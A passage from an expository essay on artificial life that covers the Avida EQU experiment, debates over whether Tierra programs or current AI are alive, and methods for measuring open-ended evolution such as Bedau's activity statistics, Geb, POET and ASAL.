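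The harmful mutation might have contributed nothing to EQU and survived only because a beneficial one followed it. To test this, the researchers reversed the harmful mutation in the program that had just acquired EQU. EQU disappeared, so the mutation had been necessary in that program. They found the same in two of the other 22 populations. Evolution can therefore sometimes reach a complex function through a change that is harmful when it happens, as long as the next useful mutation comes quickly.

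The researchers also disabled the instructions of this first successful program one at a time. It had 60 instructions, and disabling any one of 35 of them made EQU fail. Those 35 did not have to appear together, because nearly all were already there before EQU worked, and 22 of them were also needed for simpler functions.

### How much did the designers put in?

The designers' choices explain much of what evolved in both systems. Ray wrote a language in which parasites were possible, and Lenski's team rewarded each step on the way to EQU.

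Taylor (2002) pointed out in *The Control of Dynamical Systems by Evolved Constraints* that Tierra's programs can interact with their surroundings only in a few predefined ways. Parasitism depends on Ray's rules that programs can execute one another's code and that a search for a template continues beyond the program's own block. If Ray had confined the search to that block, the parasite 45aaa could never have reproduced. Ray acknowledged that the instruction set and operating system determine which relationships can evolve, including parasitism. But he had introduced templates to help programs survive mutation, and he had written the ancestor only to test the simulator, so he made parasites possible without planning them. Anyone who designs the rules for a population of self-copying programs risks allowing behavior they didn't plan in the same way.

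Taylor drew a different lesson, that we can't learn much about how life first arose from a world carefully built to support organisms, since the original world presumably wasn't. This is a fair point about Tierra and Avida, which both start from a working ancestor. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started from random soups without one, and *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (C G, LaBar and colleagues, 2017) used Avida itself to study how self-replicating programs originate.

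Ray's comparison of four languages supports part of the objection, since the same process of mutation and selection went differently in each. *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures* (2013) later focused on instruction set design.

Lenski and colleagues expected the complaint that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that could be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that this is exactly what evolutionary theory requires. The experiment still refutes the claim that selection can never build a complex function, but it doesn't show how often useful intermediates occur in nature, or whether they are as evenly spaced and generously rewarded as the functions in the table. The researchers removed one, two or all eight of the simpler rewards but nothing in between, so EQU might need six of them to evolve or only two.

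The rewards did not determine the programs, though, because they specified the correct output but not how to produce it. The 23 successful populations took between 51 and 721 mutational steps to reach EQU, and their first solutions depended on between 17 and 43 instructions. The other 27 populations had the same language, ancestor and rewards but never reached EQU.

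## Could a digital organism be alive?

When Ray called ordinary genetic algorithms "not alive", he meant it literally, because he regarded the programs in Tierra as living things. Langton wrote in 1986 that he wanted to build models that would stop being models and "become examples of life themselves". *The Ontological Basis of Strong Artificial Life* (Olson, 1997) quotes this line as an example of an astonishing claim. The strong claim of artificial life is that such systems can be alive. The weak claim is only that they are useful models, so the experiments with Tierra and Avida lose none of their value if the strong claim is false.

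### Langton's argument

Langton's 1989 chapter contains an argument for the strong claim, which comes down to three steps:

1. Life depends on organisation, whatever the material.
2. A computer can realise that organisation.
3. A computer can therefore host life.

Langton took his emphasis on organisation from the theory of computing. In the early twentieth century, logicians found that they could fully describe a mechanical procedure without mentioning what carries it out. The same program can run on gears, relays or transistors. Langton concluded that "machineness" belongs to a machine's logical form. *Is Metabolism Necessary?* (Boden, 1998) quotes him as saying that life, likewise, is "a property of the organization of matter" and not of the matter itself. He thought computers could realise such an organisation because a general-purpose computer behaves like whatever machine its program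 describes.

Langton did not think that life is a computation, "at least as we now understand the term", so showing that living is more than computing does not by itself refute him.

The conclusion follows only if "organisation" means the same thing in both premises. In a program, it means the order of the logical steps. In a bacterium, it may mean a membrane that keeps some molecules in and lets others through, and the reactions that renew the membrane. Engineers can build a steam engine from various metals, so it also depends on its organisation, but a perfect simulation of a steam engine won't pull a train.

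Von Neumann saw this difficulty in his own work. He said that by treating the parts of his machines as abstract, one had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half, because the theory no longer explains how real molecules could make up such parts. Langton replied that the discarded half matters to someone who wants to explain how life on Earth comes from chemistry, but not to someone studying how lifelike behaviour comes from simple parts. This defends the weak claim well but doesn't help the strong claim, because the dispute there is about whether the discarded half is essential to life. The theoretical biologist Howard Pattee called this group of questions the symbol–matter problem. Evan Thompson lists among them whether every living thing must combine a symbolic description, such as a genome, with a material body, or whether that combination is an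 accident of life on Earth.

In another argument that Olson quotes, Langton held that any definition broad enough to include all known biological life will also include certain computer processes. Taken literally, this is false, since "contains nucleic acid" covers all known life and no software. Langton could fairly call that definition parochial. A less parochial definition, one that requires metabolism, covers every cell and still excludes software, but it also excludes viruses, which use the metabolism of the cells they infect. Anyone who counts viruses as alive has to loosen the definition, and some programs may then qualify. Much of Langton's argument therefore depends on whether viruses are alive, which biologists have never agreed on.

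### Four definitions and four test cases

Ray counted a system as living if it replicates itself and is capable of open-ended evolution, meaning evolution that keeps producing new forms.

Farmer and Belin doubted that any single property could define life, because each one they considered either included things that are plainly not alive or excluded things that are. In their list of properties, a living thing is a pattern rather than a particular set of atoms, since our cells are replaced many times during our lives. It or its relatives reproduce. It stores a description of itself, has a metabolism and responds to its surroundings. Its parts, unlike a rock's, depend on one another, so breaking it in two often kills it. It survives small disturbances, and its lineage can evolve. They called the list "far from adequate" and treated life as a matter of degree.

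Bedau defines life by supple adaptation, a population's ability to keep producing new and suitable responses as circumstances change. On his view, the adapting population is alive in the primary sense, and individuals are alive because they belong to such a population or come from one. Boden argues that life requires metabolism, by which she means that an organism uses matter and energy to build and maintain its own body.

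The definitions give different results for a computer virus, a mule, Langton's loop and a Tierra parasite:

| Definition | Computer virus | Mule | Langton's loop | Tierra parasite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | No | No | No | Yes, if Tierra's evolution is open-ended |
| Farmer and Belin | Mostly | Yes | Partly | Mostly |
| Bedau | No | Yes, through its parents' species | No | Yes, while its population keeps adapting |
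| Boden | No | Yes | No | No |

Farmer and Belin compared the computer virus with their list of the properties of life. It copies itself, stores its own description, responds to changes in the computer and uses the computer's energy much as a biological virus uses a cell's. They thought it fell short mainly on stability and evolution, because random changes to its code nearly always destroyed it and programmers wrote the new versions. Langton's loop does worse on their list. It reproduces and its parts depend on one another, but a stray cell can wreck it and its program never varies.

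The parasite copies itself only by running a host's code. If "self-replicating" meant replicating without help, Ray's definition would exclude the parasite, but it would also exclude biological viruses. His requirement of open-ended evolution is harder to meet, because evolution in his own runs levelled off. Oddly, under Bedau's definition the same parasite could be alive early in a run and not alive later, after its population had stopped adapting.

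Boden objected to making evolution part of the definition of life. Under such a definition, a population that had stopped evolving would count at best as dormant, and whether a mule was alive would depend on facts about its ancestors rather than about the mule. Creationism, the belief that God made each species separately, would also be self-contradictory, although biologists reject it because of the evidence, not the meaning of "life". She conceded that evolution explains so much in biology that scientists might reasonably decide to redefine "life" to include it.

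Langton complained that whenever researchers satisfied a definition of life, somebody added a condition to it. One of his examples was the biochemist Gerald Joyce's definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution. The word "chemical" excludes software no matter what it does, so this definition can't help anyone decide whether software should be excluded. Langton's complaint is fair when critics add a condition only to keep programs out, but biologists listed metabolism as a feature of life long before anyone wrote a self-copying program.

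### Simulated storms and real copying

A common objection to the strong claim is that nobody gets wet in a simulated storm. In *Levels of Functional Equivalence in Reverse Bioengineering* (1994), Stevan Harnad argued that virtual life "can no more be alive than a virtual forest fire can be hot".

A simulated storm or fire is not a real one, but some simulations do produce what they simulate. A program that simulates a pocket calculator really adds numbers, and two simulated chess players play a real game of chess. Comparing life to a storm already assumes that the strong claim is false, just as comparing it to addition assumes that the claim is true. The storm comparison therefore needs an independent argument that life consists partly of physical effects that the computer does not produce.

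A more useful approach is to ask of each property of life whether the program has it or only represents it. Harnad's fuller argument suggests how to tell. He held that a computer model is a system of symbols that matches life only under an interpretation people supply. This is true of *Creatures*, a 1990s computer game in which players hatch and raise furry animals called norns. Each norn has a simulated body chemistry with 255 substances, which the game's designers used to model glucose, toxins and antibodies. The glucose is a number with a label, and the game would run exactly as before if a programmer changed the label to "petrol".

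When a program in Tierra copies itself, electrical states in one part of the computer's memory cause matching states in another part, whether or not anyone regards the program as an organism. Reproduction, inheritance and selection therefore really happen in Tierra, whereas digestion in *Creatures* is only represented. So the storm comparison applies to the way norns eat, but not to the way Tierra's programs replicate.

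Harnad could accept all this and still deny that the programs are alive. In an earlier paper, *Artificial Life: Synthetic Versus Virtual* (1993), he allowed that a synthetic organism made of unfamiliar materials could be alive if it had the relevant causal interactions with the real world. Tierra's programs have very few, since they do little except occupy memory and use processor time. Harnad was unsure how closely a synthetic organism would have to match natural life, but he suggested that a match good enough to fool the "Blind Watchmaker", Richard Dawkins's name for natural selection, would probably do. He left open whether that would require the same molecules.

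In 1989, Pattee distinguished simulations, which represent living things, from realisations, which are living things. He argued that no improvement in a simulation turns it into a realisation. Bedau cites him as someone who ridiculed the idea that a simulation could be alive, while Olson lists him among those who gave the strong claim at least guarded support. Both readings can be right if Pattee was rejecting simulations but not everything that might arise inside a computer. He proposed that organisms that emerged there might count as real if they could make measurements, by which he meant classifying their surroundings for themselves. Tierra's parasites find their hosts by searching for a template, but they did not evolve this ability, because Ray wrote the search into the instruction set. In his later *The Physics of Symbols*, Pattee grouped Tierra and Langton's loop with models that disregard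 elementary physical laws altogether.

Philosophers of mind had already debated a similar question. Functionalists define a mental state such as pain by what it does, so something made of quite different material from a brain could also have it. Boden notes that Hilary Putnam's original definition would in principle allow a mind made of angels jumping on and off immaterial pinheads. Elliott Sober brought this debate to artificial life in *Learning from functionalism* (1992), and Olson cites him alongside Harnad as a critic of virtual organisms.

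Functionalism supports the strong claim less than it seems to. People make mousetraps from wood, steel or glue, so a trap's function matters more than its material. But that function is to catch mice, and a simulated trap catches only simulated mice. A defender of digital life has to show that a program can perform the functions essential to life rather than only simulate them. A program can copy itself, but it may not be able to maintain a body.

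### Does life need a metabolism?

Boden's objection is that maintaining a body is essential. She separated three meanings of "metabolism":

- **Dependence on energy.** Digital organisms qualify, since they vanish when someone pulls the plug. Langton and Ray both pointed this out.
- **A supply of energy that the individual spends on its behaviour.** Grey Walter's robotic tortoises, Elmer and Elsie, qualify because they broke off what they were doing to recharge their batteries. A simulated animal whose "energy" is a score in the program does not.
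- **The use of energy and matter to build and maintain the organism's own body.** Biologists normally mean this, and neither software nor existing robots qualify.

Boden accepted that other chemistries might support life, perhaps even without carbon, and ruled out only life in software. Steve Grand, the main designer of *Creatures*, regarded its norns as primitive forms of life, but Boden replied that they have no actual glucose or metabolism.

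The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela reached a similar conclusion from a starting point closer to Langton's. They defined a living thing by its organisation, which they called autopoiesis, or self-making. An autopoietic system is a network of processes that keeps producing its own parts and boundary. In the 1970s Milan Zeleny modelled one on a grid with about twenty rules. A catalyst turns nearby raw material into links, which join into a closed membrane. The membrane lets raw material in but traps the catalyst, so the cell keeps making links and can repair a gap when a link breaks down. Neither Zeleny nor Maturana and Varela thought this cell was alive, because it made itself only in simulated space. They agreed with Langton that organisation defines life, but they required a physical body to have that organisation.

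Boden argued that the only reason anyone has for dropping metabolism from the definition of life is a functionalist view that assumes what it should prove. She was right that the strong claim, that a digital organism could be alive, needs a good reason for dropping it. The fact that all known cellular organisms metabolise is weaker evidence that life requires metabolism, because they may have inherited it from a common ancestor.

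Her better reason is that bodies fall apart. A cell's molecules break down and its energy dissipates, so it has to keep rebuilding itself to last. A program in Tierra has this problem to a much lesser degree, because engineers maintain the computer and its memory preserves what is written there. Her argument explains why every body needs a metabolism, but not why every living thing needs a body. The two sides then agree about what digital organisms do, but disagree about which properties define life.

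### What exactly would be alive?

Olson asked what a programmer is pointing at when he points to the screen and calls something alive. He considered three main answers.

A digital organism might be a pattern of information, but a pattern can't grow or die. Corrupting a copy of a program doesn't change the program itself, the thing an author copyrights. The organism might instead be an electrical process in the computer. But then an elephant's metabolism, also a complicated process, would presumably be alive too, and there would be two living things where we thought there was one. Or the organism might be a physical object, made of the bits of metal and silicon that the running program joins into a unit. Olson found this last view the most defensible, though strange. Such a creature would be "more vegetable than animal", because it could move only by taking in more hardware or giving some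 up, and it would leave "a wiry corpse" when the program stopped.

Langton denied that computers themselves would be alive, but a few pages earlier he had written that they might be organised so that "they can become alive". Olson did not say he had refuted the strong claim, and his dilemma is less serious for an evolving population than for an individual. Biologists already follow a gene through many physical copies without having to decide whether the gene is a pattern or an object. But someone who says that a particular parasite is alive should be able to identify the thing that is alive.

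Whether a digital organism could be alive was still unsettled in 2007. Chu and Ho (2007), in *Computational Realizations of Living Systems*, found no convincing example of a living system in a computer, but also no hard argument that life could not be modelled as a computational process. Rennard (2004), in *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life*, called the belief that life is computational "a matter of faith".

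### Is current AI alive?

Writers have since made the strong claim about AI. In *A New Form Of Life*, an essay in the magazine *Noema*, Haseltine (2026) claimed that AI is alive "by any working definition that draws on biology rather than philosophy or religion". William Haseltine is a former Harvard Medical School professor who founded several biotechnology companies. He defines a living system as one that reproduces, produces variants, undergoes selection and uses energy from its environment. A month later, in *Kunstig intelligens er en ny form for liv* ("Artificial intelligence is a new form of life"), Breivik (2026) told Norwegian readers that they must stop thinking of AI as technology if they want to understand what is happening.

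Haseltine has a good answer to the objection that AI can't be alive because it depends on hardware and electricity that people provide. A virus depends on cells, and people depend on an atmosphere and a food supply, so depending on an environment can't disqualify something from being alive. He also points out that a virus genome made in a laboratory does nothing by itself, but once inside a cell it directs the cell's machinery to copy it.

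A virus's genome directs its own copying, which most AI systems do not do. A different molecule in the same cell would not usually get copied. A language model is a file of numbers, and engineers copy it with commands that would copy any other file. Langton's test for self-reproduction requires the parent to direct the building of the copy, so an ordinary language model does not reproduce itself by that test. An organism can need human help to reproduce and still be alive. Growers have to propagate seedless bananas, for example, but once planted, a banana plant builds its own body from soil, air and light.

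Haseltine's definition also includes too much. If people may do the copying, varying and selecting, a word processor has all four of his properties, because companies copy it, release new versions and keep the ones that sell, and the computers that run it use electricity. Haseltine could accept that a word processor is slightly alive, as Farmer and Belin's sliding scale might allow, but then calling AI alive is much less remarkable than it sounds. If he requires a system to copy itself, most current AI does not qualify, although a program that copied itself between computers and passed on its variations would come closer to qualifying.

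Boden answered his point about energy in a paper written 28 years earlier. His criterion is the weakest of her three kinds of metabolism, and a desk lamp satisfies it. Her own definition draws on biology and excludes AI, so his claim about "any" such definition is false. The physicist Adam Frank makes a related case in *Why organisms are more than machines*, using the philosopher Hans Jonas's 1966 work on metabolism. Frank argues that even the simplest cell differs from a rock because it is constantly active in keeping itself alive.

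For AI safety, whether a program counts as alive matters less than which properties of life it has. Farmer and Belin recalled that a self-copying program spread across ARPA's computer network in the autumn of 1988 and brought machines at many universities and national laboratories to a standstill, though they did not consider such programs fully alive.

### Being alive and mattering morally

Whether people owe anything to a digital organism is a separate question from whether it is alive. Bacteria are alive, but hardly anyone thinks it wrong to kill them with soap. Many philosophers hold that a creature matters morally because it can suffer or enjoy itself, and none of the four definitions of life in the table includes either ability.

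ALife researchers raised ethical questions early but wrote little about them. Bedau's *Philosophical Aspects of Artificial Life* (1992) includes ethics among the areas in which the field raises philosophical questions. Farmer and Belin gave the ethics of experimenting on artificial organisms one footnote, which refers readers to the science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem. Boden was more definite about norns. Players spoke to them as if they were alive, and some mourned a dead norn although they could hatch another at the touch of a button, but she concluded that norns neither enjoy their lives nor suffer.

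Haseltine states that his definition requires neither a nervous system nor pain, so even if AI were alive in his sense, it would not follow that AI can suffer. In *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* (2026), published in the same magazine eight months earlier, the neuroscientist Anil Seth argues against conscious AI and holds that consciousness is more likely to be a property of life than of computation. Inferring from the two essays that AI, being alive, is probably conscious would require "life" to mean the same thing in both.

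## Open-ended evolution and how to measure it

Ray made open-ended evolution part of his definition of life, but his own runs of Tierra levelled off, and so did other digital worlds that researchers measured in the 1990s. Evolution on Earth has continued for nearly four billion years and has produced trees, beetles and people from single cells. It works by copying, variation and selection, and Tierra has all three. Perhaps the digital worlds were too small, their runs were too short, or evolution needs something else that nobody had built in.

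### What counts as open-ended

In *A procedure for testing for Tokyo Type 1 Open-Ended Evolution*, Alastair Channon (2024) describes what researchers at a series of workshops meant by open-ended evolution. They mainly meant continuing novelty, growing complexity and major transitions, such as the change from solitary animals to colonies. We can try these meanings on two machines that are clearly unlike life. One prints a random 100-digit number every second. The other prints a row of ones that grows by one digit every second.

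The workshops specified adaptive novelty, meaning novelty that helps its carriers survive or reproduce. Neither machine produces this, but both would be open-ended if any new output counted as novelty, which is why the workshops added the requirement. The random number generator, for example, would almost certainly not repeat itself within the lifetime of the universe.

If open-ended evolution is defined as unlimited growth in complexity, whether a system qualifies depends on how complexity is measured. If complexity means size, the growing row becomes more complex for ever. *Passing the ALife test* (Channon, 2001) reports that Chrystopher Nehaniv defined open-ended evolution as unlimited growth in a measure of complexity, then showed that a trivial system satisfied his definition. Another measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the object. A row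 of a million ones scores low because a very short program can print it. But random digits score as high as anything can, so a machine that printed longer and longer random numbers would also qualify as open-ended.

Neither machine undergoes major transitions, but these are too rare to be a practical test. Biologists usually count no more than about ten in the history of life, so a researcher could watch a digital world for months without seeing one and learn little from their absence.

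Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, include an observer in the definition. The observer sees a series of artifacts, which may be organisms, designs or strategies, and uses them to predict later ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the artifact at time T after seeing everything up to time t, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for this observer if it meets two conditions:

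- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. Something harder to predict is always still to come.
- Learnability: for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the series always makes the prediction better.

The random number generator fails on novelty because, once the observer has learned that all digits are equally likely, later numbers are no harder to predict than the next one. Repeatedly switching the generator to a new, arbitrary distribution would produce novelty, but past numbers would not help the observer predict future ones. The growing row fails because anyone who notices the rule can predict every later row perfectly.

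The growing row does count as open-ended, though, for a simple enough observer. Suppose the observer always expects the last row it saw to appear again, and the error is the number of digits by which this is wrong. Then ℓ(t, T) = T − t, which grows as T increases and shrinks as t increases, so both conditions hold. Hughes and colleagues accept that open-endedness depends on the observer. In their example, a series of aircraft designs is open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which can't learn from it, or for a superintelligent alien, which already knows it all. For AI research, they take humans as the most important observers.

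Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham doubt that any such measure can work. According to *Adaptive Exploration in Lenia with Intrinsic Multi-Objective Ranking* (2025), they argue that a truly open-ended system will move outside any measure chosen beforehand. Hughes and colleagues disagree, because their observer keeps learning. But they require the observer to fix the error measure in advance, so it will still miss any novelty in features that this measure leaves out.

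### Measuring evolution by persistence

Mark Bedau and Norman Packard had earlier developed statistics that need no judgement about what is interesting. They reasoned that a useful innovation lasts, so its age is evidence of its usefulness. Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998), in *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, begin by choosing the components to follow, such as genotypes, and give each one a counter. The activity aᵢ(t) of component i is the number of time steps for which it has existed so far, or zero if it is absent at time t. They then calculate four quantities:

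- Diversity, D(t), is the number of components present.
- Total activity is A(t) = Σ aᵢ(t), the sum of all the counters.
- Mean activity is A(t) / D(t).
- New activity is (1 / D(t)) Σ aᵢ(t), where the sum includes only components whose activity lies between two limits, a₀ and a₁. The limits pick out components that have lasted long enough to seem useful but are not among the oldest.

Suppose a small world contains genotypes P, Q, R and S at various times, and the limits for new activity are 2 and 3:

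| Step | P | Q | R | S | Diversity | Total | Mean | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | – | – | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | – | 3 | 7 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 4 | 4 | – | 2 | – | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | – | 3 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 6 | – | 4 | 2 | 3 | 12 | 4 | 0.67 |

Q dies out after step 3, and the total loses its three units. P adds one unit at every step by surviving, so the total could rise forever in a world where nothing new happened. Bedau and colleagues therefore also look at new activity. They put a system in class 1 if it has no adaptive activity, in class 2 if new activity continues but total activity stays bounded, and in class 3, their test for open-ended evolution, if new activity continues and total activity grows without limit.

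A component can also last by luck. To allow for this, they run a neutral copy, or "shadow", beside each simulation. Whenever an organism is born in the real run, a randomly chosen parent reproduces in the shadow, and whenever one dies, a randomly chosen shadow organism dies. The shadow has the same mutation rate as the real run. Because no shadow genotype has any advantage, only activity above the shadow's level counts as adaptive.

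They applied this to Echo, John Holland's model in which agents fight, trade and mate according to strings of letters they carry. With no mutation, a single genotype occupied the world and its age rose by one at every step. The same happened in the shadow, so the adaptive activity was zero. At very high mutation rates, almost every child differed from its parent and selection could preserve nothing. With moderate mutation and frequent interaction, Echo reached class 2, but it did not reach class 3 at any setting they tried.

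### The contrast with fossils

For comparison, Bedau and colleagues used two catalogues of fossil families, one of 7,111 families from all kingdoms and one of 3,358 marine animal families. Diversity rose over the long run despite several mass extinctions, new activity stayed positive, and mean activity was bounded, which put life on Earth in class 3. *A Comparison of Evolutionary Activity in Artificial Evolving Systems* (Bedau, Snyder and colleagues, 1997) had already compared the fossil record with two other digital worlds, neither of which showed a similar rise.

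The evidence for Earth is weaker than the evidence for Echo. Nobody can run a shadow of the Earth, so Bedau and colleagues assumed that any family that left fossils must have been well adapted. They also acknowledged that recent rocks contain more fossils, which exaggerates the rise in diversity. They defined "unbounded" as growth that stays proportional to time forever, which no finite record can establish.

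The two sides of the comparison also differ enormously in size, since the fossil families come from a whole planet and the Echo runs took place in a world with a single site. The results are good evidence that Echo levelled off, but they don't show whether it lacked some ingredient or just needed more space.

### Geb passes the test

In 2001, Channon reported that his system, Geb, was the first self-contained artificial system to reach class 3. *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents* (2006) describes it in detail. Geb is a 20-by-20 grid with at most 400 agents. Each agent is controlled by a small neural network that takes its inputs from the networks of neighbouring agents. An agent can mate with the agent in front of it, kill it, turn left or right, or move forward. Geb has no fitness function, so selection comes only from what the agents do to one another.

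In every run, the first successful species turned in tight circles while trying to mate and kill at the same time. Signals from neighbours doing the same kept each agent moving. "Rebels" then appeared, whose networks responded to these signals by making them turn towards the circling agents and try to kill and mate with them. After that, Channon could say little more about new species than that they shared features with the old ones but were different.

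He therefore turned to the activity statistics. He used parts of the genetic rules from which the networks grow as components, and counted only rules in use. The run he reported lasted six million steps and included more than 580 million births. Diversity stayed bounded, because a network could have at most 20 neurons and the world had room for only one or two species. But mean activity kept rising and new activity remained positive, so total activity grew too. Seventeen of his 20 runs behaved like this. In two others the population nearly died out, and in the remaining run a mutation left the only species fighting but never reproducing.

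Channon then found two weaknesses in the test. First, the shadow drifts. After millions of random choices, its population has little in common with the real one, so it no longer indicates what luck alone would have produced there. Second, one very old component can dominate the mean. If a world always holds 50 components and one of them never dies out, that component adds t/50 to the mean, which then grows forever whatever happens to the other 49. Channon proposed using the median instead. Geb's median activity, after subtracting the shadow's, seemed to be bounded, but Channon trusted this result no more than the positive one because both relied on a drifting shadow, and he called the outcome inconclusive.

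By 2006 he had revised the test. He reset the shadow to an exact copy of the real population at regular intervals and compared the two component by component. A rule gained a point if it was present only in the real population and lost one if it was present only in the shadow. The revised test also required the median to keep rising, and Geb passed it. Stout and Spector tried to get the test to accept plainly unlifelike systems, including populations with random selection and populations whose fitness function changed at regular intervals, but none passed.

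The original test may have been easier to satisfy. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution*, Maley built toy models that he believed passed it, and concluded from their "underwhelming success" that open-endedness must require more. Channon disputes that they passed, since one had less new activity than its shadow, another had lower mean activity, and Maley had examined both only during their early growth.

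Geb's result is probably not a statistical accident, but the statistics cover only which rules exist and for how long. Different rules can produce the same network, and this became more common as the runs went on, so some of the new rules may have changed nothing about the agents. In 2024 Channon wrote that Geb was still the only self-contained artificial system to have passed the test, and that its "poor behavioral transparency" made its later evolution hard to observe. Geb may have produced novelty that nobody could recognise, or passing the test may require much less than what happened on Earth. Geb probably isn't open-ended for human observers under Hughes and colleagues' definition, because people can't learn to predict agents they don't understand.

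De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, applied Channon's procedure to Sinapayen's Tree of Life Simulation, in which agents eat one another and pass on traits such as speed and lifespan. They ran it 20 times for two million steps and classified the activity curves by eye. Before any comparison with a shadow, total activity seemed unbounded in eight runs, bounded in four and unclear in eight. No run passed the full test, and new adaptive activity was mostly zero in all of them. The components they tracked were genes, with each value of a trait treated as a gene, and they thought the system might do better if the components were individuals or species.

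### Why digital worlds level off

The simplest explanation of the plateau is that the worlds are too small. Geb's 400 agents left little room for a second species, and a rare accident could wipe out everything that had evolved. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent that learned to solve tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, had 25 billion task variants to learn from, yet Hughes and colleagues report that novelty began to level off after about a month of training. AdA's developers found that a larger neural network and more tasks each let it handle a wider range of environments, so size was part of the problem. Channon's procedure therefore includes a step to check whether diversity and complexity keep increasing without limit as researchers enlarge the world.

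More room does not help if there is nothing new to do with it. Lenski's Avida experiment, for instance, rewarded only nine functions. On Earth, organisms create opportunities for other organisms: trees feed beetles, and beetles feed parasites. Lisa Soros and Kenneth Stanley included this among four conditions that they considered necessary for open-ended evolution:

1. Individuals must meet some minimal criterion before they can reproduce.
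2. New individuals create new ways to meet that criterion.
3. Individuals decide for themselves how to interact with the world.
4. The way the system encodes individuals does not limit how complex they can become.

Tierra arguably met all four of Soros and Stanley's conditions for a while. Its programs had to get themselves copied, hosts gave parasites a new way to be copied, each program's own code determined what it did, and genomes could grow. Tierra's evolution still levelled off, but this doesn't contradict Soros and Stanley, who did not claim that their conditions were sufficient.

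Another possible cause is that designers fix the basic components in advance, as Taylor complained of Tierra. Animals evolved to communicate by sound and light because physics already allowed it, and nobody had to plan for speech. The same problem affects measurement, since a count of genotypes would miss a new kind of component. Bedau and colleagues expected a major innovation to show up indirectly, as multicellular life would in a count of cell types. They saw no such sign in Echo and took this as evidence that no major innovation had occurred.

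### Worlds that set new problems

POET, which Stanley, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Rui Wang developed at Uber, was an attempt to prevent the supply of niches from running out. It evolves obstacle courses together with the simulated two-legged walkers that learn to cross them:

1. The program makes small random changes to existing courses.
2. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers.
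3. Each walker trains on its own course.
4. From time to time, the program tries walkers on one another's courses and replaces a walker if another does better.

The transfers are important because a walker can learn something on one course that it turns out to need on another. Hughes and colleagues report that POET's walkers eventually crossed courses that walkers trained directly on them could not.

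All of POET's many niches are stretches of ground to cross. Hughes and colleagues expect POET to level off once its walkers can cross every terrain that its encoding can describe. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, also points out that POET still trains its walkers towards a fixed measure of success, which is always to cross the terrain.

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system announced in 2025, is further from open-ended evolution. A person supplies a problem and a program that scores solutions. Language models propose changes to a population of programs, and the system builds on those that score well. Among other results, it found a method for multiplying two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best earlier method of its kind. If the score is the number of multiplications, it can't fall below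 some minimum, and a perfect search would eventually reach that minimum and stop. A person would then have to choose a new problem, because AlphaEvolve doesn't choose its own.

A system that is trained or selected by a score can still be open-ended under Hughes and colleagues' definition. They count AlphaGo, which trained by playing Go against itself, because its opponent improved along with it and human players could keep learning from its new strategies. They also list FunSearch, an earlier Google DeepMind system that evolves programs against a score, though they note that it works only in specific domains. That seems too generous for FunSearch or AlphaEvolve working on a single problem. If mathematicians keep supplying problems, the discoveries may well continue without end, but then much of the open-endedness comes from the mathematicians.

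### An image model as judge

Current projects often use foundation models, large neural networks trained on huge collections of text or images, to judge what is new. Kumar, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models*, used CLIP, a model that turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers) so that images with similar content get similar vectors. Their method, ASAL, runs a simulation, takes pictures of it at intervals and finds how closely each picture resembles the most similar earlier one. If v(T) is the vector for the picture at time T, the search looks for the simulation with the lowest average over T of

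max ⟨v(T), v(T′)⟩, over all T′ < T,

where the brackets stand for similarity. A frozen pattern scores badly because every picture matches the one before. A blinking pattern does no better, because it keeps returning to pictures already seen.

Kumar and colleagues scored all the cellular automata that resemble Conway's Game of Life. Each rule determines whether a cell will be alive at the next step, based on whether it is alive now and how many of its eight neighbours are alive. There are 18 combinations of these conditions, and so 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible rules. The Game of Life ranked in the top 5 per cent, so up to about 13,000 rules may have scored higher. The highest-scoring rules produced patterns that neither settled down nor exploded.

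ASAL also found unfamiliar cell-like forms in Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life, and new kinds of group movement among boids. Those searches looked for variety across many simulations rather than novelty within one. Kumar and colleagues did not search Lenia or boids for open-endedness because early trials suggested that neither could sustain novelty for long.

CLIP is reasonable for a first search, since nobody could watch 262,144 simulations. Kumar and colleagues found that it produced a more interesting variety of patterns than comparing raw pixels did, but they judged this by eye. Their claim that CLIP can stand in for a human observer depends mainly on earlier research with image models, and a model trained on pictures from the internet may work poorly on abstract grids.

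ASAL's measure of novelty also has a mathematical limit. CLIP's vectors have a fixed number of dimensions, so only finitely many of them can all differ from one another by more than a given amount. If a run continues long enough, the vector for every new picture must be close to the vector for an earlier one. ASAL can therefore rank simulations by how long they stay novel, but it can't identify one that stays novel forever. *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) adds a second model that keeps generating new targets for ASAL to search for in Lenia. This removes the fixed target, but the limit on how many pictures can be distinguished remains.

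### Language models as inhabitants

In the *TerraLingua* experiments of March 2026, LLM agents move around a grid, gather energy, talk, reproduce and die. They can also write texts, called artifacts, which stay in the world after their author dies and which other agents can read and modify. Text is rich in meaning, and *TerraLingua* attributes the plateau in older systems to worlds that had too little of it.

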